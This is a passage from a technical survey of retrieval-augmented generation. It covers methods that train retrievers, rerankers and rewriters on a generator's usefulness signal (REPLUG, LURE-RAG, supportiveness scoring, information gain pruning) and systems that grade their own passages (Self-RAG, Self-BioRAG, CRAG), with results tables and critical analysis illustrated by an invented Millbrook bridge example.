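Another approach is to let the generator decide which passages are good. Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, trained a retriever this way while leaving the language model unchanged. They compare two distributions over the documents that the retriever returns for an input *x*. One is the retriever's own preference:

$$P_R(d \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(d,x)/\gamma}}{\sum_{d'} e^{s(d',x)/\gamma}}$$

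The other comes from $u_d$, the language model's probability of the correct output *y* when it reads document *d*:

$$Q(d \mid x,y) = \frac{e^{u_d/\beta}}{\sum_{d'} e^{u_{d'}/\beta}}$$

The constants γ and β, both 0.1 in the experiments, control how strongly the top documents dominate. The loss is the average over training inputs of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the retriever's distribution is from the target:

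$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \mathrm{KL}\big(P_R(d \mid x) \,\|\, Q(d \mid x,y)\big)$$

Here are invented scores for the Millbrook question and a model that doesn't know when the tunnel opened.

| Passage | Matching score | Retriever's share | Probability of "1931" | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.80 | 42.6% | 0.05 | 0.02% |
| P2 | 0.75 | 25.8% | 0.90 | 99.94% |
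| P3 | 0.75 | 25.8% | 0.05 | 0.02% |
| P4 | 0.60 | 5.8% | 0.05 | 0.02% |

The loss here is about 5.1 and would be zero if the two share columns matched. On this question, training on the generator's signal raises the score of P2, the passage with full support, and lowers the scores of the others.

Shi and colleagues trained their retriever on 800,000 stretches of text from the Pile, a large mixed collection, instead of on questions. They used the first half of each stretch to predict the second. A document can help with this by sharing the text's subject and vocabulary, without supporting any particular statement. The training signal came from GPT-3 Curie, and they tested the retriever on eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. An off-the-shelf retriever improved the models' predictions by 4.7% on average, and the trained one by 7.7%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Codex scored 68.3%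 without retrieval, 71.4% with the off-the-shelf retriever and 71.8% with the trained one, so most of the gain came from adding retrieval rather than from training the retriever.

Chandra, Ganguly and Ounis (2026), in *LURE-RAG*, leave the retriever alone and train a reranker. Each passage's label *U* is the quality of the answer that the generator writes from that passage alone. They also change the loss, on the grounds that REPLUG's treats a mistake at the bottom of the list the same as one at the top. Their stronger version, UR-RAG, fine-tunes a small neural model with

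$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \sum_{j > i} \left(\frac{1}{i} - \frac{1}{j}\right)\log\left(1 + e^{s_j - s_i}\right)$$

where *i* and *j* are two passages' ranks by utility, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the scores the reranker gives them, and the sum covers only pairs with different utility. Pairs in the wrong order add most to the loss, and the bracket sets how much each pair counts. For the passages ranked 1 and 10 by utility it is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and for those ranked 9 and 10 it is only about 0.01.

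LURE-RAG itself is a cheaper version that uses LambdaMART, a set of decision trees, and 14 simple features such as passage length, shared words and the BM25 score. If the passage $d_i$ should rank above $d_j$, the training signal for the pair is

$$\lambda_{ij} = \frac{-\sigma}{1 + e^{\sigma(s_i - s_j)}} \cdot \Delta \mathrm{NDCG}_{ij}$$

where σ is a constant and the last factor is the change in nDCG from swapping the two. This nDCG uses utility labels, so the measure that usually scores relevance here scores how much each passage helped.

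The reranker chose five of the ten passages BM25 retrieved. Its training labels came from Phi-3 mini, and the same trained reranker was used with all three generators. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained a correct answer.

| Passages in the prompt | NQ, Llama 3.2 1B | NQ, Phi-3 mini | NQ, Qwen 2.5 14B | TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 1B | TriviaQA, Phi-3 mini | TriviaQA, Qwen 2.5 14B |
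|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 19.7 | 23.2 | 22.6 | 27.8 | 35.7 |
| BM25's top five | 28.8 | 26.8 | 35.5 | 28.4 | 34.9 | 39.8 |
| Reranker with REPLUG's loss | 29.3 | 29.0 | 37.8 | 30.3 | 36.0 | 41.1 |
| LURE-RAG | 28.9 | 28.2 | 37.1 | 29.7 | 35.7 | 40.6 |
| UR-RAG | 30.0 | 29.3 | 38.2 | 31.1 | 36.8 | 41.9 |

UR-RAG beat BM25's ranking by 1.2 to 2.7 points. Chandra and colleagues conclude that utility is a better guide than relevance, but their relevance baseline is BM25 with no reranker. A reranker trained on relevance labels might also have beaten that baseline, so the experiment shows that utility labels work but leaves open whether they work better than relevance labels. The feature that mattered most in LURE-RAG was the BM25 score, which measures word match, so for these questions matching the topic was still the best single clue to whether a passage would help.

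### Usefulness labels from a language model

These two methods need a correct output for every training example. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Utility-Focused Annotation*, avoid that by having a language model label passages for nearly 500,000 search queries from the MS MARCO dataset. For each query, they mix the passage that a person had marked as positive with hard negatives from two retrievers. The model then works in three steps:

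1. It selects the passages that are relevant to the question, from up to 16 at a time.
2. It writes a provisional answer from those passages.
3. It selects or ranks the passages that are useful for producing that answer.

The gap between steps 1 and 3 roughly shows how often a model labels a passage relevant but not useful. Qwen 2.5 32B labeled 6.2 passages per query relevant and only 2.9 useful. The human-marked passage was among the relevant ones for 92.8% of queries and among the useful ones for 84.8%. Llama 3.1 8B was much less selective, labeling 13.8 relevant and 7.7 useful. Some of the extra passages probably contain the answer, since people marked only one per query.

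When each query has several positives, some will be poor. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the loss to treat a query's positives as one group, which the retriever has to rank above the negatives. A bad positive can then keep a low score without raising the loss much.

Retrievers trained on the step 1 labels performed poorly, and those trained on the step 3 labels did better at both retrieval and answering. This is one of the cleaner comparisons because the annotator and the pool of passages stayed the same. Training on the usefulness labels also worked better than training on labels based on how well a generator answered from each passage.

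On MS MARCO, retrievers trained only on the model's labels were slightly worse than those trained on human labels. On BEIR, a collection of retrieval benchmarks from other domains, they were significantly better for both retrieval and answer generation. Training first on the model's labels and then on 20% of the human labels matched training only on the full set of human labels on MS MARCO, and using the full set in the second step beat it. The human-trained retriever probably had an advantage on MS MARCO because its training and test labels came from the same source.

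The method depends on the provisional answer. If the model wrote "1927" in step 2 because it had seen P1 and P4, step 3 would label P4 as useful and might reject P2.

### "Supportiveness" as a change in perplexity

*Supportiveness-based Knowledge Rewriting for Retrieval-augmented Language Modeling* (2024) trains a third kind of component, a rewriter that condenses the retrieved passages before the generator reads them. Its signal starts from the generator's perplexity on the correct answer, which is 1 if the model is certain of every word and higher the more the answer surprises it. The supportiveness score of a passage *c* for a question *q* is

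$$ss(q,c) = \frac{\mathcal{P}_{\text{raw}} / \mathcal{P}_{\text{retrieval}}}{\sigma(\mathcal{P}_{\text{raw}})}$$

where the two perplexities are without and with the passage, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The division by σ is a correction for what the model already knows. If a model can answer without help, even a perfect passage barely changes its perplexity, as the paper shows with 500 TriviaQA questions that a model had answered correctly. But perplexity is never below 1, so σ is never below 0.73, and the correction can raise a score by at most 37%. With invented numbers for P1 and P2, the effect looks like this:

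| | Perplexity without passage | With P1 | With P2 | Score of P1 | Score of P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that doesn't know the date | 20 | 20 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 18.2 |
| Model that knows the date | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

P2 entails the answer in both rows, but it scores the same as P1 for the model that knows the date. The method treats passages and rewrites as unhelpful when they score below 1, so P1 wouldn't count as unhelpful for either model. Entailment depends only on the two texts, whereas this score, like any measure of utility, also depends on the model.

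It still worked well as a training signal. GPT-4 wrote several rewrites for each question, and the scores determined which ones were used to train the Mistral 7B-based rewriter and which ones it was trained to prefer. Across six tasks, Llama 2 7B averaged 33.6% exact match with five raw passages, 42.5% with GPT-4's rewrites and 43.6% with the trained rewriter's. Llama 2 70B averaged 48.9%, 51.5% and 52.2% in the same three settings.

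Retrieval scores couldn't change because the retriever stayed the same. The score doesn't measure whether a rewrite is faithful to the passages. A rewriter that added the right year from memory would get an excellent score, even though the cited original passage wouldn't support that year.

### Information Gain Pruning

A system can also apply a generator's signal when it answers a question, without training anything. Information Gain Pruning, from Song and colleagues, measures how uncertain the generator is at each word as it answers. It takes the *K* most likely next words, calculates the entropy *H* of their probabilities, divides by the highest possible value, and averages over the *T* words of the answer:

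$$NU(q) = \frac{1}{T \log K}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t(q) \qquad IG(d,q) = NU(q) - NU(q \mid d)$$

The information gain *IG* is the drop in uncertainty when the prompt includes passage *d*. The system sorts passages by this value and removes any below a threshold. It needs no labels or correct answers, but it must generate a trial answer for each candidate passage and one with no passage.

The table gives averages over five question-answering benchmarks, with BM25 as the retriever and Qwen 2.5 7B as the generator.

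| Method | One passage: F1 | Prompt tokens | Five passages: F1 | Prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 order | 0.221 | 217 | 0.288 | 837 |
| Cross-encoder relevance reranker | 0.274 | 216 | 0.286 | 837 |
| Sorting by information gain, nothing removed | 0.249 | 216 | 0.288 | 837 |
| Removing passages with a gain below 0 | 0.282 | 191 | 0.310 | 511 |
| Removing passages with a gain below 0.05 | 0.312 | 115 | 0.322 | 203 |

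Information gain was worse than the relevance reranker at picking the single best passage (0.249 against 0.274), and did better only when it could leave passages out. Song and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to removal, and the results in the table support this. But none of the relevance rerankers dropped passages that scored below a threshold. A cross-encoder that did so would also have shortened the prompts, and might have closed part of the gap.

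The threshold needs tuning. F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.05 on all five benchmarks and fell when a stricter one removed passages the model needed. Song and colleagues warn that the best value may change with the generator.

Certainty also isn't the same as support. Suppose the generator assigns equal probability to four years, so its uncertainty is 1. After reading P4, which dates the tunnel, it puts 97% of its probability on 1927 and 1% on each of the others. Its uncertainty falls to 0.12, for a gain of 0.88. If P2 instead leads it to put 97% on 1931 and 1% on each of the others, P2 gets the same score. The rule can remove passages that leave the generator uncertain, but it keeps those that make it confident in a wrong answer.

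### Baidu's production tests

Zhong and colleagues report tests of their Answer Support ranker in Baidu's AI search. The old system was a small model trained for relevance, while the new one uses a larger language model trained on Answer Support labels.

A language model with a fixed set of criteria rated both the retrieved documents and the answers. People judged only the answers, comparing the old and new systems' answers to the same query side by side, in random order and without knowing which was which.

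| Measure | Judge | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that contribute to the answer and are trustworthy | Language model | +3.7 points |
| Queries where at least 80% of documents pass that test | Language model | +4.8 points |
| Queries where all documents pass and at least one is strong | Language model | +6.4 points |
| Answers with no serious failing on five criteria | Language model | +4.8 points |
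| Answers that people preferred, minus those they liked less | People | +2.0% |

The retrieval gains partly reflect how they were measured, because the judge checks whether a document contributes to the answer, which the new ranker learned to predict and the old one didn't. The human comparison is better evidence because it compares only the final answers. Its gain is small, at +2.0%, and Zhong and colleagues don't say how many pairs of answers people compared. With 1,000 pairs and 60% ties, the standard error would be about 2 points, and the gain could easily be chance. With 10,000 pairs and the same share of ties, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, and the gain would probably be real.

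The upgrade also changed the labels, the size of the model, and how much of each document it could take in. The old type of ranker handles only short inputs. The new one compresses each document in advance into a few vectors, so it can use much longer documents at the same speed. A larger model trained on the old relevance labels might have produced much of the same gain, but the paper doesn't test this.

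By testing a change on real queries against a working system, an operator can show that it improved the product for its users, which few academic experiments can do. The test can't show which part of the change was responsible, and outsiders can't repeat it. The operator also chooses what to publish, and all ten upgrades in the paper have positive results on every measure.

People preferred the answers by a much wider margin, +8.9%, when Baidu added a step that cuts unhelpful text from the retrieved documents than when it improved the ranking. Like Song and colleagues' results, this suggests that a system gains more from removing text than from better ranking.

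### Do utility labels fit only one generator?

A label that records how much a passage helped Phi-3 may be wrong for a model with different knowledge. Earlier tests of LLM-specific utility found that each model answered best from the passages that had helped it. In their 2026 tutorial, Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which general labels transfer better between models, while specific ones may work better for the model they came from.

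The training studies suggest that the labels transfer reasonably well. REPLUG's training signal came from Curie and improved the predictions of all eight models, from 117 million parameters to 175 billion. UR-RAG's labels came from Phi-3 mini and helped Qwen 2.5 14B about as much as Phi-3 itself. Neither study trained a separate reranker for each generator, so they don't show how much performance is lost by using another model's labels. Support labels avoid this problem, because P2 contains the date whichever model reads it. An operator who changes generators every few months might prefer them for that reason alone.

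### Likelihood without support

A passage can make the right answer more likely without supporting it. "The Millbrook bakery was founded in 1931" has no information about the bridge, but a model that has to answer with a year may copy 1931 from it. If that is also the right year for the bridge, REPLUG's loss would count the bakery passage as good, and LURE-RAG would give it the highest score if the model answered correctly. A citation to the passage still would not support the answer.

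The opposite error, giving a supporting passage no credit over the others, is just as possible. If the generator already knows the date, the probability of "1931" might be 0.90 with any passage. REPLUG's target shares would then be 25% each, so the retriever would learn that P1 and P2 are equally good. In LURE-RAG, no passage would have higher utility than another, so the question would contribute nothing to training. Utility labels are therefore most informative about facts the generator doesn't know. People also need retrieval most for those facts, so the loss may not matter much for accuracy. It matters more if users expect to check the sources, since a system still needs P2 to cite it.

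### Passages that help only together

Most of these methods score one passage at a time. In the REPLUG example, P3 and P4 get the same target share as P1, although together they establish the date. When answering, REPLUG also gives the model the input with one document at a time and averages the predictions, so P3 and P4 never appear in the same prompt. Chandra and colleagues leave the dependence between passages to future work, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that their score can miss passages that are needed together.

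Two of the approaches handle this better. Zhang and colleagues' annotator sees a list of passages and a provisional answer, so it can mark P3 and P4 as useful together, provided that P4 survives the relevance step. Baidu's simulator has a language model judge the finished answer and searches again if something is missing. It then grades each document from 0 to 4 by how much it contributed to the accepted answer, including whether it provided something the others lacked, so P3 and P4 could both get high grades. Replacing click data with this feedback gave a net human preference of +4.8%, more than double the gain from the Answer Support ranker.

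A ranker that sees one document at a time can sometimes find a missing premise if the question makes it predictable. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a user in Beijing who asks for the latest time to register a submission to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference. The page with the deadline uses "Anywhere on Earth" time, so the user also needs to know how to convert it. The new ranker included pages on the time difference, even though they don't mention the conference. A capable model can guess from the question that time zones will matter. The question about the Millbrook bridge contains no clue that the tunnel matters, so a system would have to read P3 first and then search again.

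### When the two objectives rise together

Relevance and support give the same result for most passages in a collection. Of millions of passages, nearly all are neither about the Millbrook bridge nor useful for dating it, so both objectives exclude them. When the main problem is finding the right part of the collection, a retriever trained for usefulness therefore also gets better at finding relevant passages. Zhang and colleagues' results on unfamiliar domains are the best example. This overlap also explains why the BM25 score was LURE-RAG's most important feature.

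Training for relevance and training for support differ over the last few passages, all of which are about the bridge. Entailment tuning improved scores for the first result by up to 3.3 points, but for the first 100 by less than one. Among these last passages, a small difference in relevance can hide the whole difference between P1 and P2, and a system that can drop passages gains more than one that can only reorder them. Here, Song and colleagues also found that their strictest rule gave the best answers but the worst nDCG.

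Relevance and support differ most when a premise is off topic. A ranker trained on relevance or on single-passage utility is likely to put P4 near the bottom. A ranker could learn to keep it only from labels that take other passages into account.

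## Self-RAG and other systems that grade their own passages

A system can also leave its retriever unchanged and judge the passages when a question comes in. Self-RAG, from October 2023, is the best-known example. Its generator grades each passage, writes a sentence from it, grades how well the passage supports that sentence, and keeps the sentence with the best total score. With Llama 2 models, it cited its sources far more accurately than similar systems, but its answers on the same test weren't correct more often. Self-RAG grades one passage at a time, so it can't detect that P3 and P4 together date the Millbrook bridge. Several systems from 2026 are better suited to that problem because they list what a question requires and search until they find it.

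### Four kinds of reflection token

*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds special "reflection tokens" to a language model's vocabulary. The model generates them between the sentences of its answer, as it does ordinary words.

| Token | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Whether the next sentence needs a search | Yes, no, or continue with the current passage |
| ISREL | Whether the passage has useful information for the task | Relevant, irrelevant |
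| ISSUP | Whether the passage supports the sentence the model wrote | Fully, partially, no support |
| ISUSE | Whether the answer is a helpful response | 1 to 5 |

ISSUP has the same three levels as the TREC support grades, and its lowest level also covers sentences that the passage contradicts. ISUSE doesn't depend on the passages or on whether the answer is true, so a clear and complete answer with the wrong date can get a 5.

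### Training the critic and the generator

Training has four steps:

1. GPT-4 labels thousands of examples for each kind of token, using a separate prompt for each kind.
2. A Llama 2 7B model, the critic, learns to predict GPT-4's labels.
3. The critic works through about 146,000 existing pairs of requests and answers, inserting tokens into the answers and retrieved passages where a search would help.
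4. The generator, Llama 2 7B or 13B, learns to write this text, tokens included. The training loss skips the retrieved passages, so the model isn't trained to reproduce them.

After training, the system no longer needs the critic, because the generator writes the grades itself.

Asai and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels against their own judgement on 20 examples of each kind, and then checked the critic against GPT-4.

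| Token | GPT-4 labels collected | GPT-4 agrees with the researchers | Critic agrees with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | 12,594 | 95% | 93.8% |
| ISREL | 19,317 | 95% | 80.2% |
| ISSUP | 11,181 | 90% | 93.5% |
| ISUSE | 3,831 | 80% | 73.5% |

The critic learned to grade support better than relevance, even though relevance has only two values and the most training examples. The generator learned to grade from the critic, so its grades are three steps removed from human judgement.

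Retrieval is easier in training than in real use because the answers already exist in step 3. The retriever searches with the request and the whole answer. For the Millbrook question, its query would be something like "When did the Millbrook bridge open? 1931", which should make P2 easy to find. In real use, it has only the question and whatever the model has written so far.

The critic then identifies relevant passages that fully or partially support the existing sentence. If several qualify, the one with the highest retrieval score goes into the training text. A passage that supports only part of the sentence can therefore be chosen over one that supports all of it, if the retriever scored it higher.

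### How Self-RAG chooses a sentence

In use, the generator starts by estimating the probability that it needs a search. If the probability of "yes", as a share of "yes" and "no" together, is above a threshold, the retriever returns several passages (five by default). The threshold was 0.2 for most tasks. The generator reads each passage separately and writes one candidate sentence from each. With the default weights, the score of a sentence *y* written from passage *d* is

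$$f(y, d) = p(y \mid x, d, y_{\text{prev}}) + 1.0\,s_{\text{ISREL}} + 1.0\,s_{\text{ISSUP}} + 0.5\,s_{\text{ISUSE}}$$

where *p* is the probability the model gives the sentence, *x* is the request and $y_{\text{prev}}$ is the answer so far. Each *s* comes from the probabilities of the possible tokens. The system keeps the two best candidates, continues the answer from both, and returns the best complete sequence at the end.

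The main text of the paper defines each *s* as the probability of the best token alone, such as "fully supported". The appendix gives a different formula in which partial support counts half:

$$s_{\text{ISSUP}} = \frac{p(\text{full}) + 0.5\,p(\text{partial})}{p(\text{full}) + p(\text{partial}) + p(\text{none})}$$

Self-RAG also turns the five usefulness grades into −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 and averages them, weighted by the probability of each grade, so an unhelpful answer loses points.

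In an invented example, passage A is an article about the Millbrook bridge's design that gives no date, and the model adds one from memory: "The Millbrook bridge opened in 1929." Passage B is a long history of the county's railways that mentions 1931, and the model writes that date.

For A, suppose the probabilities of full, partial and no support are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The support score is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30. For B they are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, which gives 0.90.

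| | Weight | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text probability | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Relevance | 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Support | 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Usefulness | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Total | | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| Total without support | | 1.95 | 1.60 |

B wins, but A would win without the support score. An operator can change the weights without retraining, and B wins here as long as the weight on support is above about 0.58.

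A topical passage can still win under the default total. If A's sentence had a support score of 0.60, perhaps because the model gave too much credit for the shared subject, A would win 2.55 to 2.50. An operator can also set a hard rule that discards any sentence the model grades as having no support.

### What the tokens measure

Despite its name, ISREL is much closer to answer support than to topical relevance. The GPT-4 prompt requires a passage to be relevant to the request and also provide useful information for completing it. In one of the prompt's two examples, the request is to search for the minimum age to serve in the US House of Representatives, and the passage gives the minimum age for the Senate. The correct label is "irrelevant". By that standard, P1 is also irrelevant, even though it is entirely about the bridge.

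ISSUP measures citation support because it compares the passage with a sentence the model has already written. Neither ISSUP nor ISREL, Self-RAG's relevance token, measures topical relevance alone, so their grades can't be used to tell whether better topical relevance improves support.

ISSUP grades only whether the passage supports the generated sentence, so a misleading passage can lead to a wrong sentence with a high grade. Asked who wrote *The Lie*, Self-RAG retrieved a passage about *Lying*, an essay by Sam Harris, and answered "The author of The Lie is Sam Harris". It graded the passage relevant and the sentence fully supported. A human annotator judged both grades wrong because the passage is about a different book with a similar title.

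Self-RAG can catch other errors. In one example, it wrote that the businessman Rory Tapner had been chief executive of the bank Coutts since 2010. The passage it was using says he stepped down in 2015, and Self-RAG graded its own sentence as contradictory.

The instructions for support grades are inconsistent. They reserve "fully supported" for sentences that are almost identical to part of the passage, which would rule out a simple derivation such as adding four years to 1927. But their only worked example is lenient. In it, a sentence describing word embeddings (numerical representations of words) as useful for several tasks, including text classification, is labeled "fully supported", although the passage lists other tasks and never mentions text classification.

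The trained model can be lenient too. Asai and colleagues present an answer about when Sunday became the seventh day of the week as a good example. One sentence says that Constantine's adoption of Sunday as a day of rest made it the seventh day. Self-RAG graded that sentence fully supported, but the extract they print says only that two kinds of week continued side by side after his decree. As a support judge for TREC, GPT-4o made the same mistake when it gave credit for a shared theme.

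Self-RAG doesn't grade every sentence for support. In a biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov, it graded the first sentence, which the passage fully supports. It then continued with the same passage and wrote two more sentences without grading them. One gives his birthplace as Moscow, a detail that isn't in the passage.

Writing one candidate per passage also makes derived answers difficult. No candidate for the first sentence can use both P3 and P4. The model could write "The bridge opened four years after the tunnel" from P3, search again with that sentence in the query, and find P4. It could then write "The tunnel opened in 1927, so the bridge opened in 1931". P4 alone doesn't support the second half, so the answer would depend on whether the model took its previous sentence into account.

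### How much the support score contributes

To find out which components matter, the researchers trained a 7B version on 50,000 examples and removed or changed one component at a time. The table gives the results from *Self-RAG* (2023) for PopQA (only the questions on obscure subjects), PubHealth (health claims to judge true or false), and ASQA (ambiguous questions that need long answers). The ASQA column is the share of correct short answers that appear in the model's answer.

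| Version | PopQA | PubHealth | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 45.5 | 73.5 | 32.1 |
| Trained without the critic's tokens | 42.6 | 72.0 | 18.1 |
| Search only when the model's own token says yes | 28.3 | 72.6 | – |
| Top passage only | 41.8 | 73.1 | 28.6 |
| Support score removed | 44.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 |

Using only the retriever's top passage lowered Self-RAG's score by 3.7 points on PopQA and 3.5 on ASQA. Removing the support score lowered it by 1.4 and 1.5 points, so choosing among several passages without the support score still kept about 60% of the gain over using only the top passage.

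The remaining scores could partly make up for the removed one, because ISREL also measures whether a passage is useful. Asai and colleagues didn't remove ISREL alone, so the experiment can't show whether it or the removed score contributes more. The differences are also small. On PopQA, 1.4 points is about 20 of 1,399 questions. The 1.5-point difference on ASQA could easily be chance, because that test had only 150 questions.

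How the system decided when to search mattered much more on PopQA. When it searched only if the model generated the retrieval token, rather than whenever that token's probability passed the threshold, accuracy fell from 45.5% to 28.3%, close to the 24.7% it got with no retrieval. So the model was poor at recognising which questions it couldn't answer. The project page for *Self-RAG* also reports that searching less often cut performance by about 40% on PopQA and 2% on PubHealth.

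### Better citations without better answers

The largest improvement was in citations. The table gives results on ASQA, where every model had the same five retrieved passages. ALCE's entailment model scored the citations, so the gain isn't just a result of Self-RAG grading its own output. Asai and colleagues measured fluency with MAUVE, an automatic score for how closely a text resembles human writing.

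| Model (with retrieval) | Correct short answers | Fluency (MAUVE) | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, same training pairs | 31.0 | 51.2 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Alpaca 13B | 34.8 | 56.6 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama 2 chat 13B | 32.8 | 43.8 | 19.8 | 36.1 |
| ChatGPT | 40.7 | 79.7 | 65.1 | 76.6 |
| Self-RAG 7B | 30.0 | 74.3 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 31.7 | 71.6 | 70.3 | 71.3 |

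The first row is the most useful comparison because that model was trained on the same requests and answers, but without passages or reflection tokens. Self-RAG 7B had much higher citation precision than that model (66.9% versus 5.0%), but it gave slightly fewer correct short answers.

The comparison exaggerates how much self-grading improves citations. The Llama 2 baseline was trained without passages and was only instructed to cite, while Self-RAG writes each sentence from a particular passage and can cite it automatically. A model trained to cite in the ordinary way might have closed much of the gap, and ChatGPT nearly matched Self-RAG's precision without reflection tokens.

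Self-RAG 7B answered short factual questions more accurately than the Llama 2 model trained on the same pairs, scoring 54.9% against 48.7% on PopQA and 66.4% against 57.3% on TriviaQA.

Self-RAG also relied less on memory. Asai and colleagues found that only 2% of its correct answers on these two benchmarks were missing from the retrieved passages, compared with 15% to 20% for the Alpaca and Llama 2 chat models. This helps users who want to check an answer. But relying less on memory may mean fewer correct answers, since the models that Joren and colleagues tested often answered correctly from insufficient context.

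### Trading fluency for citation precision

Raising the weight on support improved citation precision on ASQA and lowered the MAUVE score. Asai and colleagues explain that longer and more fluent answers tend to contain more claims that the source doesn't fully support. For example, "The bridge opened in 1931" is easy to support, but a paragraph on why the town wanted the bridge gives the model more chances to add something the passage lacks.

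Short answers also have an advantage on other measures of precision. On biographies, the 7B model scored 81.2 for factual precision and the 13B model 80.2. The researchers say the smaller model sometimes scores higher because its answers are shorter and more closely grounded. A developer who increases the support weight should therefore also measure how much the answers leave out.

### Human checks

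Asai and colleagues had annotators check 50 sampled answers from PopQA and the biography task. The annotators judged whether each answer was both plausible and supported by its source, except those that Self-RAG had already marked as irrelevant or unsupported. They also judged whether Self-RAG's tokens were right.

| | PopQA | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible and supported | 92.5% | 70.0% |
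| ISREL token correct | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| ISSUP token correct | 90.0% | 85.0% |

About three in ten biographies failed the first check even though Self-RAG had accepted them. The ungraded sentences probably explain part of this. The annotators counted the tokens in the Bodrov biography as correct because the first sentence was supported, but judged the whole answer only partly supported.

The sample is small. Even with 50 answers per task, an observed accuracy of 90% would be consistent with a true accuracy between about 79% and 96%. Most of the sampled passages may also have been clear cases, so the check doesn't show how well the model grades passages like P1, which are on topic but lack the answer.

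### Self-BioRAG and the limits of a general critic

A critic trained on general text may not work in a specialised field. Jeong, Sohn and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Medical Reasoning through Retrieval and Self-Reflection with Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, found Self-RAG's released critic unsuitable for biomedical text. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 biomedical examples labelled by GPT-4, used it to annotate about 85,000 instructions, and trained Self-BioRAG on those instructions. They also switched the retriever to MedCPT, which was trained on searches of the PubMed database, and retrieved from medical papers, guidelines and textbooks instead of Wikipedia.

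The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions. All the models have 7 billion parameters and derive from Llama 2.

| System | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU-Med | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no retrieval | 35.2 | 36.3 | 46.3 | 39.3 |
| Llama 2 with ordinary RAG | 36.2 | 38.3 | 47.7 | 40.7 |
| Self-RAG | 31.2 | 36.5 | 45.7 | 37.8 |
| Self-BioRAG without reflection tokens | 42.5 | 41.9 | 51.1 | 45.2 |
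| Self-BioRAG | 43.6 | 42.1 | 53.9 | 46.5 |

Self-RAG scored below the plain Llama 2 model it started from. It searched Wikipedia, while the ordinary RAG system searched the medical collection. In a separate test on MMLU-Med, Jeong and colleagues also gave Self-RAG the medical collection, and its average over the six subjects rose to 48.0%, about the same as the 47.7% for ordinary RAG. So its self-grading gave almost no benefit over ordinary RAG in an unfamiliar field, even with suitable documents.

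Self-BioRAG was better, but reflection tokens account for little of the gain. Jeong and colleagues removed or replaced components one after another, and the average score fell by 1.3 points without the tokens, a further 1.6 after switching to Wikipedia, 1.5 after replacing MedCPT, and 2.9 after dropping the biomedical instructions. The tokens made the smallest difference of the four, though the size of each drop could depend on the order of the changes.

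Self-BioRAG also ran a search for only 8% to 12% of the questions, so its passage grades could affect only a small share of the answers. Running a search for every question gave almost the same average (46.2%) as letting the model decide.

On PubMedQA, which supplies a suitable passage with every question, retrieving extra passages lowered scores. Llama 2 scored 56.0% with only the supplied passage, while ordinary RAG scored 46.2%. Self-BioRAG, which grades its own passages, lost less, scoring 54.6%. Jeong and colleagues blame the noise from the extra passages.

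### Filtering with an entailment model

A separate model can grade the passages instead. In a simple version that Ori Yoran and colleagues described in 2023, an entailment model discards a passage unless the passage entails the question together with the generator's proposed answer. The filter stopped irrelevant passages from lowering accuracy, but it also discarded useful ones.

In the Millbrook case, suppose a generator reads P1 and P4 and proposes 1927. Neither passage entails that the bridge opened in 1927, so the filter correctly rejects both. But if the generator reads P3 and P4 and correctly proposes 1931, a filter that checks one passage at a time also rejects both. It would have to check the two together to accept them. Like ISSUP, the filter also can't catch an error in a passage itself.

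*Improving Retrieval Augmented Language Model with Self-Reasoning* argues that when a system uses an external model, its performance depends heavily on that model, which needs extra training and tuning. It proposes that the generator write out its own reasoning about the passages instead. This removes the need for a separate model, but the generator then judges the evidence for its own answer, as in Self-RAG.

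### Corrective RAG

Self-RAG can only choose among the passages its retriever returns. In *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), usually called CRAG, a bad grade leads to a different search. A small evaluator scores each document before the generator writes anything, and the scores determine what happens next:

- Correct: at least one document scores above an upper threshold. The system splits the documents into short strips, filters out the unhelpful ones and joins the rest.
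- Incorrect: every document scores below a lower threshold. The system discards them all and searches the web.
- Ambiguous: anything in between. The system uses both the refined documents and the web results.

According to *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026), the evaluator in Corrective RAG is a fine-tuned T5-large that scores documents from −1 to 1. The original thresholds on PopQA were 0.59 and −0.99. The system discards its documents only if they all score below −0.99, which is almost the bottom of the scale, and it skips the web search if even one scores above 0.59.

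Suppose the retriever returns P1, P3 and P4, and the evaluator scores them 0.65, 0.40 and −0.50. Because P1 is above 0.59, the system takes the "correct" action and doesn't search the web for P2. Splitting P1 into strips can remove padding but can't add the missing date. If P1 had scored 0.50, the action would have been "ambiguous", and the web search might have found P2. CRAG therefore depends on how well its evaluator distinguishes passages that support an answer from passages that are only on topic, and errors just above the upper threshold do the most harm.

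The rule also requires only one good document. This suits PopQA, where each question asks for a single fact, but it can stop the search too early when a question needs several passages.

### Searching until the evidence is enough

For questions with several steps, the system has to judge whether the passages it has found so far are enough when taken together. Search agents, which issue one query after another and read the results, make this decision after every search. An agent that stops too early answers without the evidence it needs, but unnecessary searches use time and compute and may add distracting passages.

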